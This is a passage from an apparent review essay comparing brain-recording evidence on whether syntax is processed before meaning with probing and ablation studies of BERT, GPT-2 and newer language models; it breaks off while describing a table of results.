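He also questions whether the P600 reflects repair. In another Dutch experiment, readers saw either a mild category error ("The lumberjack dodged the propelled on Tuesday", where "propeller" was correct) or a severe one ("dodged the because on Tuesday"). If the P600 reflects repair, harder repairs should produce a later or larger P600, but the severe error produced one about 250 milliseconds earlier. This counts against a simple link between the P600 and the difficulty of repair. It doesn't rule out repair, because readers may notice a severe error and start repairing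 it sooner.

### Problems with the standard German sentences

Karsten Steinhauer and John Drury argued in a 2012 review that most ELAN experiments couldn't support the conclusions researchers had drawn from them. Fewer than half of the studies in the review had found an ELAN, and most of the evidence for it came from a single type of sentence. *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs* (Fromont, Steinhauer and Royle, 2020) summarises the review and builds on it, so the two papers are not independent.

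In that type, the correct version might be "Die Bluse wurde oft gebügelt" ("The blouse was often ironed") and the incorrect one "Die Bluse wurde am gebügelt" ("The blouse was on-the ironed"). Although the last word is the same in both, the comparison is not well controlled, because the word before it differs and the response to that word is still under way when the last word begins. "Often" has more content than "on-the", so it produces a larger N400.

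The difference matters because researchers measure an ERP relative to a baseline, usually the average voltage just before the word of interest. Suppose the baseline voltage is −1 microvolt after "often" in the correct sentence and 0 after "on-the" in the incorrect one, and the last word then brings both to 0. Subtracting the baseline gives +1 for the correct sentence and 0 for the incorrect one. The incorrect sentence seems to produce a more negative response from the start of the last word, although the brain's responses to the two last words were identical.

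Many researchers tried to avoid this by taking the baseline from the first 100 milliseconds of the last word, which forces the two waves to match during that period. If the earlier words were already making the waves diverge, the difference then appears at about 100 milliseconds, when an ELAN is supposed to begin.

Steinhauer and Drury's other objection is that the sentence is not yet ungrammatical when listeners hear "ge-", because a German past participle can also serve as an adjective. For example, "am gebügelt-" could continue as "am gebügelten Jackett", as in "The blouse was pinned to the ironed jacket". A double violation such as "The cloud was on-the ironed" isn't yet absurd either, because "ironed" could still describe a noun that is about to follow. The N400 might therefore be missing because nothing was wrong with the meaning at that point.

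Hahne and Friederici found that the ELAN was equally large whether 20 or 80 per cent of the sentences contained errors. The baseline problem weakens this result too, because an artefact from the preceding word would also be the same size in both cases. The patient studies are harder to dismiss in this way, because such an artefact should not disappear after frontal damage unless the damage also changed the response to the preceding word.

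Attempts to replicate the blocking result have largely failed. Fromont and colleagues describe a study by Nickels, from Steinhauer's laboratory, that used the original German sentences with almost 200 people in seven groups, which differed in their instructions, language background and filler sentences. All the groups showed an N400 to double violations and to pure category errors. However, double violations produced a smaller N400 than purely semantic errors, perhaps because people were unsure whether to treat the word as a verb or an adjective.

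### A balanced experiment in French

Fromont and colleagues designed French sentences that avoid both problems. The word "le" means "him" before a verb and "the" before a noun, so it could precede every target word. "Elles osent le plaquer" means "They dare to tackle him", and "Elles ôtent le crapaud" means "They remove the toad". Swapping "plaquer" and "crapaud" produces the equivalents of "They dare him toad" and "They remove the to-tackle", which no later word can make grammatical.

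To vary meaning separately, they began each item with a sentence about a relevant or irrelevant situation. After a sentence about playing hockey, "a tackle" makes sense but "a toad" doesn't, and the reverse is true after a sentence about visiting a swamp. So a target could be correct, wrong in category, wrong in meaning or wrong in both. Every target appeared in every condition, so differences between particular nouns and verbs cancelled out.

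Fromont and colleagues analysed 36 readers and found no effect of category errors between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Category errors, errors of meaning and double errors all then produced an N400. Either error alone contributed roughly 1 microvolt, and the two effects added up when a word had both errors, as one would expect if the brain processes category and meaning independently and at about the same time. The P600 was large for category errors, small for errors of meaning, and about as large for a double error as for a category error alone. From this they infer that a late process draws on the same resources for category and meaning.

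Defenders of the three-phase model can point out that the participants read the sentences, whereas most ELAN findings come from listening. Gunter and Friederici had specified the display conditions under which reading should produce an ELAN, and the French experiment used the same word timing, but a spoken version would be a fairer test. The category errors also replaced one word with a quite different one, so the N400 might be a response to the unexpected word and not to its category. Even then, it would be evidence against blocking, because the brain would have processed the word's meaning despite the bad syntax.

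A more serious limitation is that the experiment varied meaning through association. Reading about hockey makes it easier to retrieve the meaning of "tackle" even if the reader never fits the word into a sentence, and the N400 also shrinks for related words in a list. The French results therefore show that people can retrieve a word's meaning despite a category error, but they are weaker evidence that people combine that meaning with the rest of the sentence.

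Evidence from Mandarin, which has few endings that mark a word as a noun or a verb, supports the same conclusion. Fromont and colleagues cite experiments in which a noun that replaced a verb, and also had the wrong meaning, produced an N400. Those experiments always compared incorrect nouns with correct verbs, so the difference in brain response might partly come from the difference between nouns and verbs. *Mandarin Chinese L1 and L2 complex sentence reading reveals a consistent electrophysiological pattern of highly interactive syntactic and semantic processing* controls for this by measuring the response to nouns and verbs on their own and subtracting it. Words that were wrong in both syntax and meaning produced waves like the N400 and P600 in native speakers and learners, but no significant ELAN in either group.

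### Grammatical sentences that produce a P600

A grammatical sentence with an absurd meaning can produce a P600 and no N400, which should not happen if the N400 reflects meaning and the P600 reflects syntax. Osterhout and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Osterhout in which readers showed this pattern at "solving" in "The mysterious crime had been solving", which is grammatical but makes the crime do the solving. "The envelope was devouring" is also grammatical but absurd, yet it produced an N400 and no P600.

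The difference is that crimes are things that people solve, while envelopes are neither eaters nor food. Osterhout and colleagues argue that the close fit between "crime" and "solve" led readers to treat the crime as the thing solved. The verb then seemed to have the wrong ending, as if the writer had meant "solved". On this interpretation, readers followed the likely meaning even though the grammar was unambiguous. This is a problem for the three-phase model, because under that model readers should build the structure of "had been solving" without difficulty. The mismatch should appear only in the phase that assigns roles, when the crime turns out to be doing the solving, and it should produce an N400.

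Harm Brouwer and others have developed another explanation, the retrieval–integration account, which doesn't require readers to see a grammatical error. On this account, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of integrating that meaning into an interpretation of the sentence. "Crime" makes "solving" easy to retrieve, so the N400 stays small, but the resulting interpretation makes little sense, so the P600 is large. Problems with grammar, meaning or the wider conversation can each make integration difficult, which would explain why such different problems produce a P600.

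The account predicts that ordinary semantic anomalies should produce both an N400 and a P600, because an odd word is hard to retrieve and integrate. The small P600 to errors of meaning in the French experiment fits this prediction, but the result for the envelope sentence doesn't. Supporters can reply that a negative and a positive wave partly cancel out when they overlap at the scalp, so a large N400 may hide a P600.

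The French data show that this kind of overlap matters. When Fromont and colleagues measured the two waves at the same electrodes, in time windows only 50 milliseconds apart, people with larger N400s to category errors tended to have smaller P600s, with a correlation of −0.61. When they moved the windows 300 milliseconds apart and chose the best electrodes for each wave, the correlation weakened to −0.30 and was no longer significant. But if overlap can explain any missing P600, the account is hard to refute with scalp recordings alone.

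In the retrieval–integration account, the brain retrieves what it knows about a word and then works out what the word contributes. Both steps can involve structure as well as meaning, so the account does not put either syntax or meaning first. Other researchers doubt that the two steps are so clearly separate. Steinhauer and Connolly, in *Event-Related Potentials in the Study of Language*, say the N400 seems to reflect the effort of activating a word, integrating it or both. Coulson and Federmeier note in *Words in context* that a word's frequency affects the N400 at much the same time as its fit with the wider context. If people always finished retrieving a word before relating it to its context, frequency should have its effect earlier.

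### Effects of meaning before 300 milliseconds

Nearly all the experiments so far rely on sentences with errors, and the brain's response to an error may have little to do with normal comprehension. Gouvea and colleagues (2010) argue that researchers have to demonstrate a link between the two rather than assume it. Studies of correct sentences avoid this problem, and some find effects of meaning earlier than the three-phase model allows.

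Huang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical Dynamics of Semantic Processing during Sentence Comprehension*, had 15 Mandarin speakers read sentences with expected or unexpected endings. In one, a man goes to the barber to trim either his hair or his moustache. Both versions made sense. The researchers shone near-infrared light into the head and measured how it scattered, which changes when neurons are active. This method can track activity in a patch of cortex about a centimetre across to within a tenth of a second. The left posterior middle temporal gyrus responded more strongly to unexpected words between 128 and 192 milliseconds. The anterior temporal lobe responded more strongly to expected words between 192 and 256 milliseconds, and the front of the inferior frontal gyrus responded more strongly to unexpected words from 288 milliseconds. Some areas were therefore sensitive to meaning,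 or at least to whether a word was expected, during the period when, in Friederici's model, the brain is only building structure.

The sample was small, and ERPs recorded simultaneously from the same people showed no significant effect before the N400. The early response might also reflect the word's written form rather than its meaning. More than three quarters of the people in a preliminary test had chosen the expected word, so the participants may have anticipated how it would look and reacted when they saw something else. Steinhauer and Connolly describe a similar response to speech, a wave that peaks at about 270 to 310 milliseconds when a word doesn't begin with the expected sound, as when "The pigs wallowed in the" ends with "pen" instead of "mud".

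Early responses to syntax could come from anticipation too. *Neural Mechanisms of Rapid Sensitivity to Syntactic Anomaly* reports early effects of syntactic errors over the back of the head, where responses to visual features are strongest. It suggests that most studies missed such effects because they had few electrodes there or looked only for the N400 and P600. It also suggests that reading words in sentences leads people to anticipate what comes next. If a reader anticipates a particular noun, the brain has processed some of its category and meaning before the word appears. The timing of responses after the word appears therefore can't show which the brain processed first. Friederici acknowledged in 2002 that her model is incompatible with such predictive interaction.

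Results from less artificial material also suggest overlap. In *Early context effects on event related potentials over natural inputs*, Yan and Jaeger (2019) found effects of context about 200 milliseconds after a word began and again during the N400. They interpret this as a cascade, in which one process passes on partial results before it has finished and later processes can influence earlier ones.

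Recent work has also made the syntactic waves look less distinct. Martin-Loeches and colleagues note that researchers still disagree over whether the ELAN and the LAN are separate responses or one that varies in timing. Three of the studies that traced the ELAN to its source in the brain had only five, six and ten participants. The LAN also occurs at the same time as the N400, and emotional content can enlarge it, shrink it or replace it with an N400. When Martin-Loeches and colleagues analysed the LAN in 76 people, they traced it to the frontal operculum, a region next to Broca's area, not to area 44, where Friederici's theory places it. They suggest, speculatively, that this region may check predictions about the forms of words. They had selected data sets with a clear LAN, so their study doesn't show how common or how purely syntactic the response is.

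### Which claims about order survive

The evidence that the brain processes syntax early is mixed. People can probably respond to a word's category within 300 milliseconds if the start of the word reveals it or the context makes it predictable. Electrodes inside the skull also picked up an early response to two-word phrases, though it may reflect their combined meaning. But effects of meaning or expectation can appear just as early, and syntax usually no longer came first when experimenters removed the early cue to category or matched the preceding words. Which comes first seems to depend on the language, the word and the context.

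The evidence is less favorable to strict serial dependence, the claim that the brain must process a word's syntax successfully before it can process the word's meaning. The Dutch experiment delayed information about category, and the N400 began before that information arrived. In the French and Mandarin experiments and the large German replication, the N400 appeared even when words had the wrong category. The main evidence for serial dependence is the blocking effect, which comes largely from German sentences that may not yet have been ungrammatical when the brain responded. Each layer of a transformer depends strictly on the layers before it, but the ERP evidence doesn't show that meaning depends on syntax in this way in the brain.

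These conclusions apply most clearly to lexical semantics, since the N400 is especially sensitive to how well a word's meaning fits its context. Combinatorial semantics must depend on syntax in some way, but it does not have to wait for syntactic processing to finish. In "The cat that the dog is biting is black", a listener can begin to interpret "the cat that the dog" before the verb arrives, and revise the interpretation as the structure becomes clearer. The sentence about the crime suggests that a likely meaning can also change how readers respond to the grammar.

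## Whether a language model's layers handle syntax before meaning

A transformer's layers always run in the same order, but training determines what each layer does. The fixed order makes a syntax-first account seem more natural for a language model than for a brain, though nothing in training requires the lower layers to work out structure and the upper ones meaning. In 2019 researchers nevertheless reported that one widely used model worked roughly this way. Their evidence came from probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's representations, so its strength depends on what a probe can show.

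### What a probe's accuracy means

To test whether a layer contains information about part of speech, researchers run a trained model on sentences in which every word is already labeled, for example as a noun or verb. They save each word's vector at that layer and train a classifier to predict the label from the vector, leaving the model unchanged. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences. Repeating this for every layer shows which layer's vectors allow the most accurate predictions.

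A probe can also recover the structure of a whole sentence, which linguists often draw as a tree of links between words. In "The boy kissed the girl", "boy" and "girl" each link to "kissed", so they are two links apart. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019), which *Derivational Probing* (2025) builds on, learns a transformation *B* of the word vectors *h* so that the distance between two transformed vectors, ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖, is close to the number of links between the words. Researchers can then rebuild the tree from these distances and count how many of its links are correct.

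High accuracy is less impressive if the task is easy. Many words have only one common part of speech, so a classifier can do well just by recognising the word. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained 26 part-of-speech probes, one for each layer of two models and one for each model's initial word vectors. All 26 labelled 85 per cent of the test words correctly. A probe may also have learned the task from its labelled training examples instead of finding the answer in the vectors.

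A more basic problem with probing is that no layer can contain more information about a sentence than its words do, because the model calculates every layer from those words. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, cite this argument from Pimentel and colleagues. A powerful enough probe could parse the original words without the model, so a simple probe measures how easy the information is to extract.

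For example, suppose that two units are each either on or off, and that a noun is plural if exactly one of them is on. A linear probe can only add up weighted activity and compare the total with a threshold, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the next layer has a unit that is on only for plurals, the probe will succeed there, even though the two earlier units already determined the answer.

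### The pipeline claim

Older language software often worked in separate steps. It labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally connected pronouns with the people or things they referred to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT, Google's fill-in-the-blank model, follows the same sequence. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

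They probed for eight kinds of information. Because a task may draw on several layers, they gave each probe access to all the layers up to a given one. If Score(ℓ) is the accuracy of the probe that can use layers 0 to ℓ, then the gain from layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1). The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

E = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here are invented scores for two tasks in a model with four layers.

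| | Word vectors only | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 2 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Task B | 50 | 62 | 66 | 70 | 80 |

The gains for Task A are 20, 6, 3 and 1, so its expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 30 = 1.5. The gains for Task B are 12, 4, 4 and 10, so its expected layer is (1 × 12 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 10) / 30 = 2.4. Task B therefore seems to come later, although layer 1 contributes most to both tasks.

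In the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers, five of the eight tasks gave these results:

| Task | What the probe has to identify | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on | 3.4 |
| Constituents | What type of phrase a group of words forms | 3.8 |
| Dependencies | How two words are grammatically related, such as subject and verb | 5.7 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 6.5 |
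| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 9.5 |

This is the order of the older software, but the differences are modest. Dependencies and semantic roles, the tasks closest to syntax and combinatorial semantics, are less than one layer apart. The upper layers also contribute little to any of these tasks. If the gains were spread evenly over all 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, and even coreference is well below that.

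The resemblance to older software also does not independently support syntax-first theories of the brain, because the software and the theories share some of their origins. According to Niu and colleagues, the strict pipeline became popular in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly under the influence of psychological theories that divided sentence comprehension into modules.

### What the average conceals

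Niu and colleagues re-examined the published results and found that all eight tasks had their largest gain in the first four layers, and six had it in the first layer. The tasks that seemed to come late were mostly those whose remaining gains were spread more evenly over the other layers, which raises the average as it did for Task B.

Niu and colleagues found that the expected layer correlated strongly with the order of the pipeline (r = 0.93), but so did the evenness of the gains (r = 0.87, ignoring the sign). Tenney and colleagues had calculated a second measure, based on how much weight a probe gives to each layer when it can use all of them. This measure correlated only weakly with the pipeline order (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a pipeline no better than a model in which syntactic and semantic information run side by side through the layers, with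 semantic information more evenly spread.

They also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the step from layer 2 to layer 3 may not be equivalent to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. This matters less if, at every layer, one task has completed a larger share of its total gain than another, as Task A has. The first task's average layer will then be lower however the layers are spaced.

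In another well-known study from 2019, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reported that BERT's lower layers capture surface features, its middle layers syntax and its top layers meaning. Niu and colleagues found little support for the claim about meaning. Accuracy peaked between layers 6 and 9 of 12 on all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones. The choice of best layer could also depend on tiny differences, such as the 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for verb tense.

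Niu and colleagues trained a new probe from 20 random starting points. With it, they could distinguish surface tasks from the rest but hardly separate syntax from meaning. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed place in the order was 0.50 with the surface tasks and 0.13 without them. However, the "semantic" tasks included tense and whether the subject and object were singular or plural, which many linguists would count as grammar. The result is therefore good evidence against the order that Jawahar and colleagues reported, but weaker evidence that BERT mixes syntax and meaning.

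### How distance can change the order

The expected layer also depends on which examples researchers choose. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured the distance between the first and last words needed for each example. Classifying a name requires only the name itself, but a subject and its verb may be many words apart. They repeated seven of the eight tasks on the 12-layer version of BERT. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and one other task, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer distances. A task can therefore seem to come later because its examples span longer distances rather than because it involves meaning.

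The effect can even reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose that the expected layer for dependencies is 3 at short distances and 6 at long ones, and that for names it is 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either distance. But if 80 per cent of the dependencies are long and 90 per cent of the names are short, the overall averages are

- dependencies: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4
- names: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3

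and names seem to come first. These numbers are invented, but Slobodkin and colleagues produced the same reversal in BERT by combining dependencies at distances of nine or more with names at distances of three to five. When they gave pairs of tasks the same mix of distances, the gap between the expected layers changed by 1.24 layers in one case. That is more than the gap between dependencies and semantic roles in the larger BERT.

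Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of distances for each task, so a single ranking means little unless researchers control for distance. But seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so BERT's behaviour still ruled out most rankings. In the two pairs of tasks they used to illustrate reversals, the classical order held at every distance. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names, and constituents had a lower one than semantic roles. So distance explains part of the apparent pipeline, but probably not all of it.

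Different probing methods can also produce drastically different orders, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found when it compared several. In one analysis, semantic roles, constituents and coreference all appeared in lower layers than part of speech, which a pipeline should handle first. The paper recommends using several methods before making any claim about order.

Results from Dutch support the general order but not a neat sequence of steps. De Vries and colleagues tested a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one on part of speech, dependencies, names and coreference, and found roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had reported. The most useful layers were consistently lower in the multilingual model. They then examined 1,720 words that at least one part-of-speech probe had got wrong. Nouns became recognisable early, while identification of verbs kept improving in higher layers.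 Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify again towards the top. The model therefore does not complete even part-of-speech tagging, the simplest grammatical task, at a single layer.

### Models that predict the next word

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, which can use the words on both sides of each word. The models behind current chatbots are decoders, which predict the next token and can attend only to earlier ones, and this affects how structure develops across their layers. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a decoder can't link "keys" to its verb until it reaches "are", so the link can't be read from any layer at an earlier word.

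*Derivational Probing* compared BERT, an encoder, with GPT-2, a decoder, using simple sentences such as "The concert caused a major stir". In BERT, links within a phrase, such as the one between "the" and "concert", developed in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its subject and object. In GPT-2, both developed at about the same depth. Even if BERT processes syntax from phrases up to whole sentences, other transformers may not.

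The same paper proposes that BERT has an ideal depth for linking the subject to the verb. In sentences where it failed to prefer the correct verb form, the 12-layer version tended to form the link too early and the 24-layer version too late. But the two versions failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentences, and in opposite directions, so the idea needs much more evidence.

Newer decoders show a broad overlap between syntax and meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that meaning is clearest in the central layers, while syntax remains prominent over a wider range. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families did best on a broad multilingual benchmark at 50 to 70 per cent of their depth. This confirms that the top layer is often not the best source of general information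 about a text, though the benchmark wasn't a test of syntax. Accuracy also depended on where within a layer the researchers read the vectors, so a layer number alone doesn't identify a single representation.

By comparison, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that, in most of the models they sampled, the structural probe recovered sentence structure best somewhere in the first half of the layers. Together, these studies suggest that structure tends to be easiest to read in slightly lower layers than general meaning, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models, tasks and methods. The original order is still influential. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of Llama 3, cites it as background, although that order was found in a different kind of model.

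### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe shows only that a property is readable at a layer, not that the model calculated it there. Each layer adds to a word's vector instead of replacing it, so information from layer 3 may still be readable at layer 15. Conversely, a layer may contain everything needed to tell singular from plural, but in a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the example of the two units.

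A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. If it did, we might expect models with more readable syntax to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), 21 of them decoders. They trained three kinds of probe to recover sentence structure and measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the nearly identical ungrammatical one.

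Across the models, probe accuracy explained almost none of the variation in BLiMP scores. The adjusted R², the share of variation explained after a correction for chance, was 0.049, 0.035 and −0.033 for the three probes. The corresponding correlations were about 0.28, 0.26 and 0, and none was significant. Of the 13 grammatical topics in BLiMP, only the agreement of words such as "himself" and "herself" had scores significantly related to probe accuracy, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted scores on one of the topics, irregular word forms.

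They also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences, using four especially difficult tests, two of agreement and two of a more complex kind of dependency. Linking a verb to its subject should help a model choose between "is" and "are", so for each pair of sentences they checked whether the probe found that link in the grammatical one and whether the model preferred that sentence. In three of the four tests, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models.

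Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all is a little too strong. With only 32 models, the first probe's result is still compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. Comparing models also can't show what happens inside any one of them. All 32 might use the structure that the probes detect but differ in their BLiMP scores for other reasons. Still, the study shows that a high probe score can't substitute for testing a model's grammar.

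More recently, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a large gap between what a model's representations encode and what the same model answers. They used sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", in which Mary is the one to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is. A model that chose the nearest noun would get the first kind right and the second wrong. Qwen3-14B, in a version given extra training to follow instructions, scored 96 per cent on sentences of the first kind. On 24 sentences of the second kind, in English, Chinese and German, it chose the correct paraphrase 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet a probe could read the correct answer to these from the model's representations every time.

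The probe's perfect score is the best result from many layers and combinations of words, so it somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy. But the probe also worked for verbs that Lu and colleagues had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised that "promise" goes with the first noun. In smaller models, the probes did seem to rely on recognising the verb. The sentences also don't test syntax alone, because who leaves depends on what "told" and "promised" mean. The results do show that a model can contain the right answer to a question about sentence structure and still give the wrong one.

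To find out where the model uses the information, Lu and colleagues copied activity from one run of a model into another, one layer at a time (activation patching), and checked whether this corrected the answer. In models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at the same layer as the probe, but in instruction-tuned models it worked best about ten layers higher. Pushing the representations in the direction the probe had found did not change the answers. The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately may therefore be far from the layer that matters for the model's behaviour, and the probe may be reading a different signal from the one the model uses.

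### Why a later layer does not wait for a parse

The layers run in a fixed order, so layer 10 can't run until layer 9 has produced its vectors. But layer 10 performs the same operations whether or not those vectors contain a correct parse, and nothing in the model checks that the syntactic analysis is complete. Because attention heads run in parallel, a single layer can also add information about both grammar and meaning to the same word's vector.

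Tenney and colleagues found a sentence for which BERT's representations settled a word's role before the type of name, whereas a classical pipeline identifies names before it assigns roles. The sentence was "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", in which "toronto" means a sports team. By layer 2 or 3, their probes identified Toronto as the one on the receiving end of the action. The probe for names first classified it as a place, and switched to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7.

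A second sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", followed the classical order more closely. The probes first labelled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to a proper noun between layers 3 and 5, and the name type changed to an organisation at layers 4 and 5, as if "China Today" were a broadcaster. The probe for roles began to label it as the one doing the blacking out only from layer 6. The two examples show that BERT can follow the classical order in one sentence without having to follow it in another, but they can't show how often each pattern occurs. The first example also doesn't show a role appearing before any syntax.

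This order is much looser than the one in Friederici's model of the brain, in which meaning can't be integrated if syntactic processing fails. Testing a language model for that stricter order would mean removing syntactic information at a low layer and checking whether the sentence's meaning still develops in higher layers. Probes alone can't settle this, because they read a model's representations without changing them.

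## Whether syntax and meaning can be separated inside a language model

To test whether a model can lose information about syntax but keep information about meaning, researchers have to remove something from the model and measure what remains, as in lesion studies of the brain. A lesion destroys tissue, whereas in a model researchers can either silence single units or erase a direction that runs across thousands of units. These two methods can give opposite answers.

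### Why single units can mislead

Suppose a language model has two units that both respond to a fact about a sentence's structure, *a*, and a fact about its meaning, *b*. Unit 1's activity is *a* + *b* and unit 2's is *a* − *b*, so neither unit is selective. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activities are 4 and 2. A later layer can recover *a* as half their sum and *b* as half their difference. If a researcher silences unit 1, the activities become 0 and 2, and the same calculation gives 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*. Because silencing one unit makes both values wrong, structure and meaning seem inseparable.

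Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates *a* from *b*. A sentence's position on one new axis, along which both units rise together, depends only on *a*. Its position on the other, along which one unit rises as the other falls, depends only on *b*. To erase *a*, the researcher subtracts the units' average, 3, from each of them, which leaves 1 and −1. Half the difference is still 1, so *b* is unchanged.

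Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrated the problem with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two units responds to both. It then adds the units' activity, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. To test whether unit 1 carries the first input, the researchers ran the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but gave unit 1 the activity it has when both inputs are 1. If unit 1 carried only the first input, the answer should have changed to "true". Instead, the total was 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stayed "false". When they undid the rotation before making the swap, the total was 0.08 and the answer changed to "true". The network did keep its two inputs separate, but testing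 single units failed to show this.

### Units that respond to grammar

Single units can still be informative. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the 67 tests in BLiMP to look for units sensitive to grammar in seven models. For each test, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they repeated the selection with different sentences, 63 to 95 per cent of the units were the same, depending on the test, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Silencing the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, while silencing random units lowered it by 1.68. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in Gemma.

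No unit was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 tests, so these are not all-purpose syntax units. The clearest grouping involved agreement. The units for different types of agreement, such as "she runs" and "these books", overlapped with each other by 15 to 23 per cent, but with the units for other grammatical topics by only 6 to 8 per cent.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also swapped nouns or verbs in correct sentences for others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33 per cent. Because this overlap is slightly smaller than the overlap between types of agreement, they conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it is larger than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, which suggests that these units have at least as much to do with the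 choice of words as with syntax in general. The researchers didn't test whether silencing the units harms the model's handling of meaning, so they couldn't have found a double dissociation. They acknowledge that studying subspaces might reveal structure that studying single units does not.

### Subtracting the average of similar sentences

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Santiago Acevedo, Alessandro Laio and Marco Baroni removed directions instead of units. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used Gemini and ChatGPT to write about 2,000 sentences of six to ten words, based on 96 templates, each a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" consists of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, an article and a plural noun. The researchers paired each sentence with a "syntax twin",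 which has the same template but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars". They also paired it with a paraphrase that has a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care".

They then estimated how a sentence's structure and meaning each contribute to its vector. To get the syntactic centroid, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same template. Those sentences have many different meanings, so averaging should largely cancel out the meanings and leave the shared structure. To get the semantic centroid, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share its meaning but not its words. Neither average included the sentence itself.

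To erase structure from a sentence vector **X**, they subtracted the part of it that points along its syntactic centroid **S**:

**X** − (**X** · **S** / |**S**|²) **S**

**X** · **S** is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |**S**|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in **S**. For example, if **X** is (5, 1) and **S** is (1, 1), then **X** · **S** is 6 and |**S**|² is 2. We subtract 6/2 = 3 times **S** from **X**, which leaves (2, −2). This has no component along **S**, because 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0. The part of **X** at right angles to **S** is unchanged. The same formula erases meaning when the semantic centroid replaces **S**.

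A template only roughly represents syntax. For example, "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She read the book about a king" share a template because they have the same parts of speech in the same order, but "with a knife" modifies "cut" and "about a king" modifies "book". Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of every template and found that each usually corresponded to one structure, but their method can't detect differences in structure between sentences that share a template.

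### What remained after the subtraction

To measure how strongly each layer reflects structure, the researchers compared each sentence's neighbourhood with that of its syntax twin. If two sentences have similar vectors because they have similar structures, their twins should have similar vectors too. For each sentence, the researchers found the nearest neighbour and ranked how close that neighbour's twin was to the sentence's own twin. If the average rank is *r* among *N* sentences, the similarity score is 1 − 2*r*/*N*, which is close to 1 if the neighbourhoods match and 0 if they are unrelated. A score of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because with 2,000 sentences it means an average rank of 300.

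The score for structure was above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of a sentence's last six tokens end to end. It was lower, though still above 0.4, when they averaged the token vectors, which discards word order. A high score in the lowest layers is unsurprising, because a word's part of speech can largely be identified from the word alone. The score for meaning, which compares sentences with their paraphrases, was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer.

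Subtracting the matching centroid lowered both scores substantially. Subtracting an unrelated sentence's centroid generally lowered them less, which suggests that the method removes something specific. However, even the wrong syntactic centroid strongly affected structure in the middle layers, and the researchers leave the reason to future work.

They also tested the altered vectors in two more direct ways. They measured how often a linear classifier picked the right template out of 96, and how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three paraphrases closest to it. The table gives the best result from any layer.

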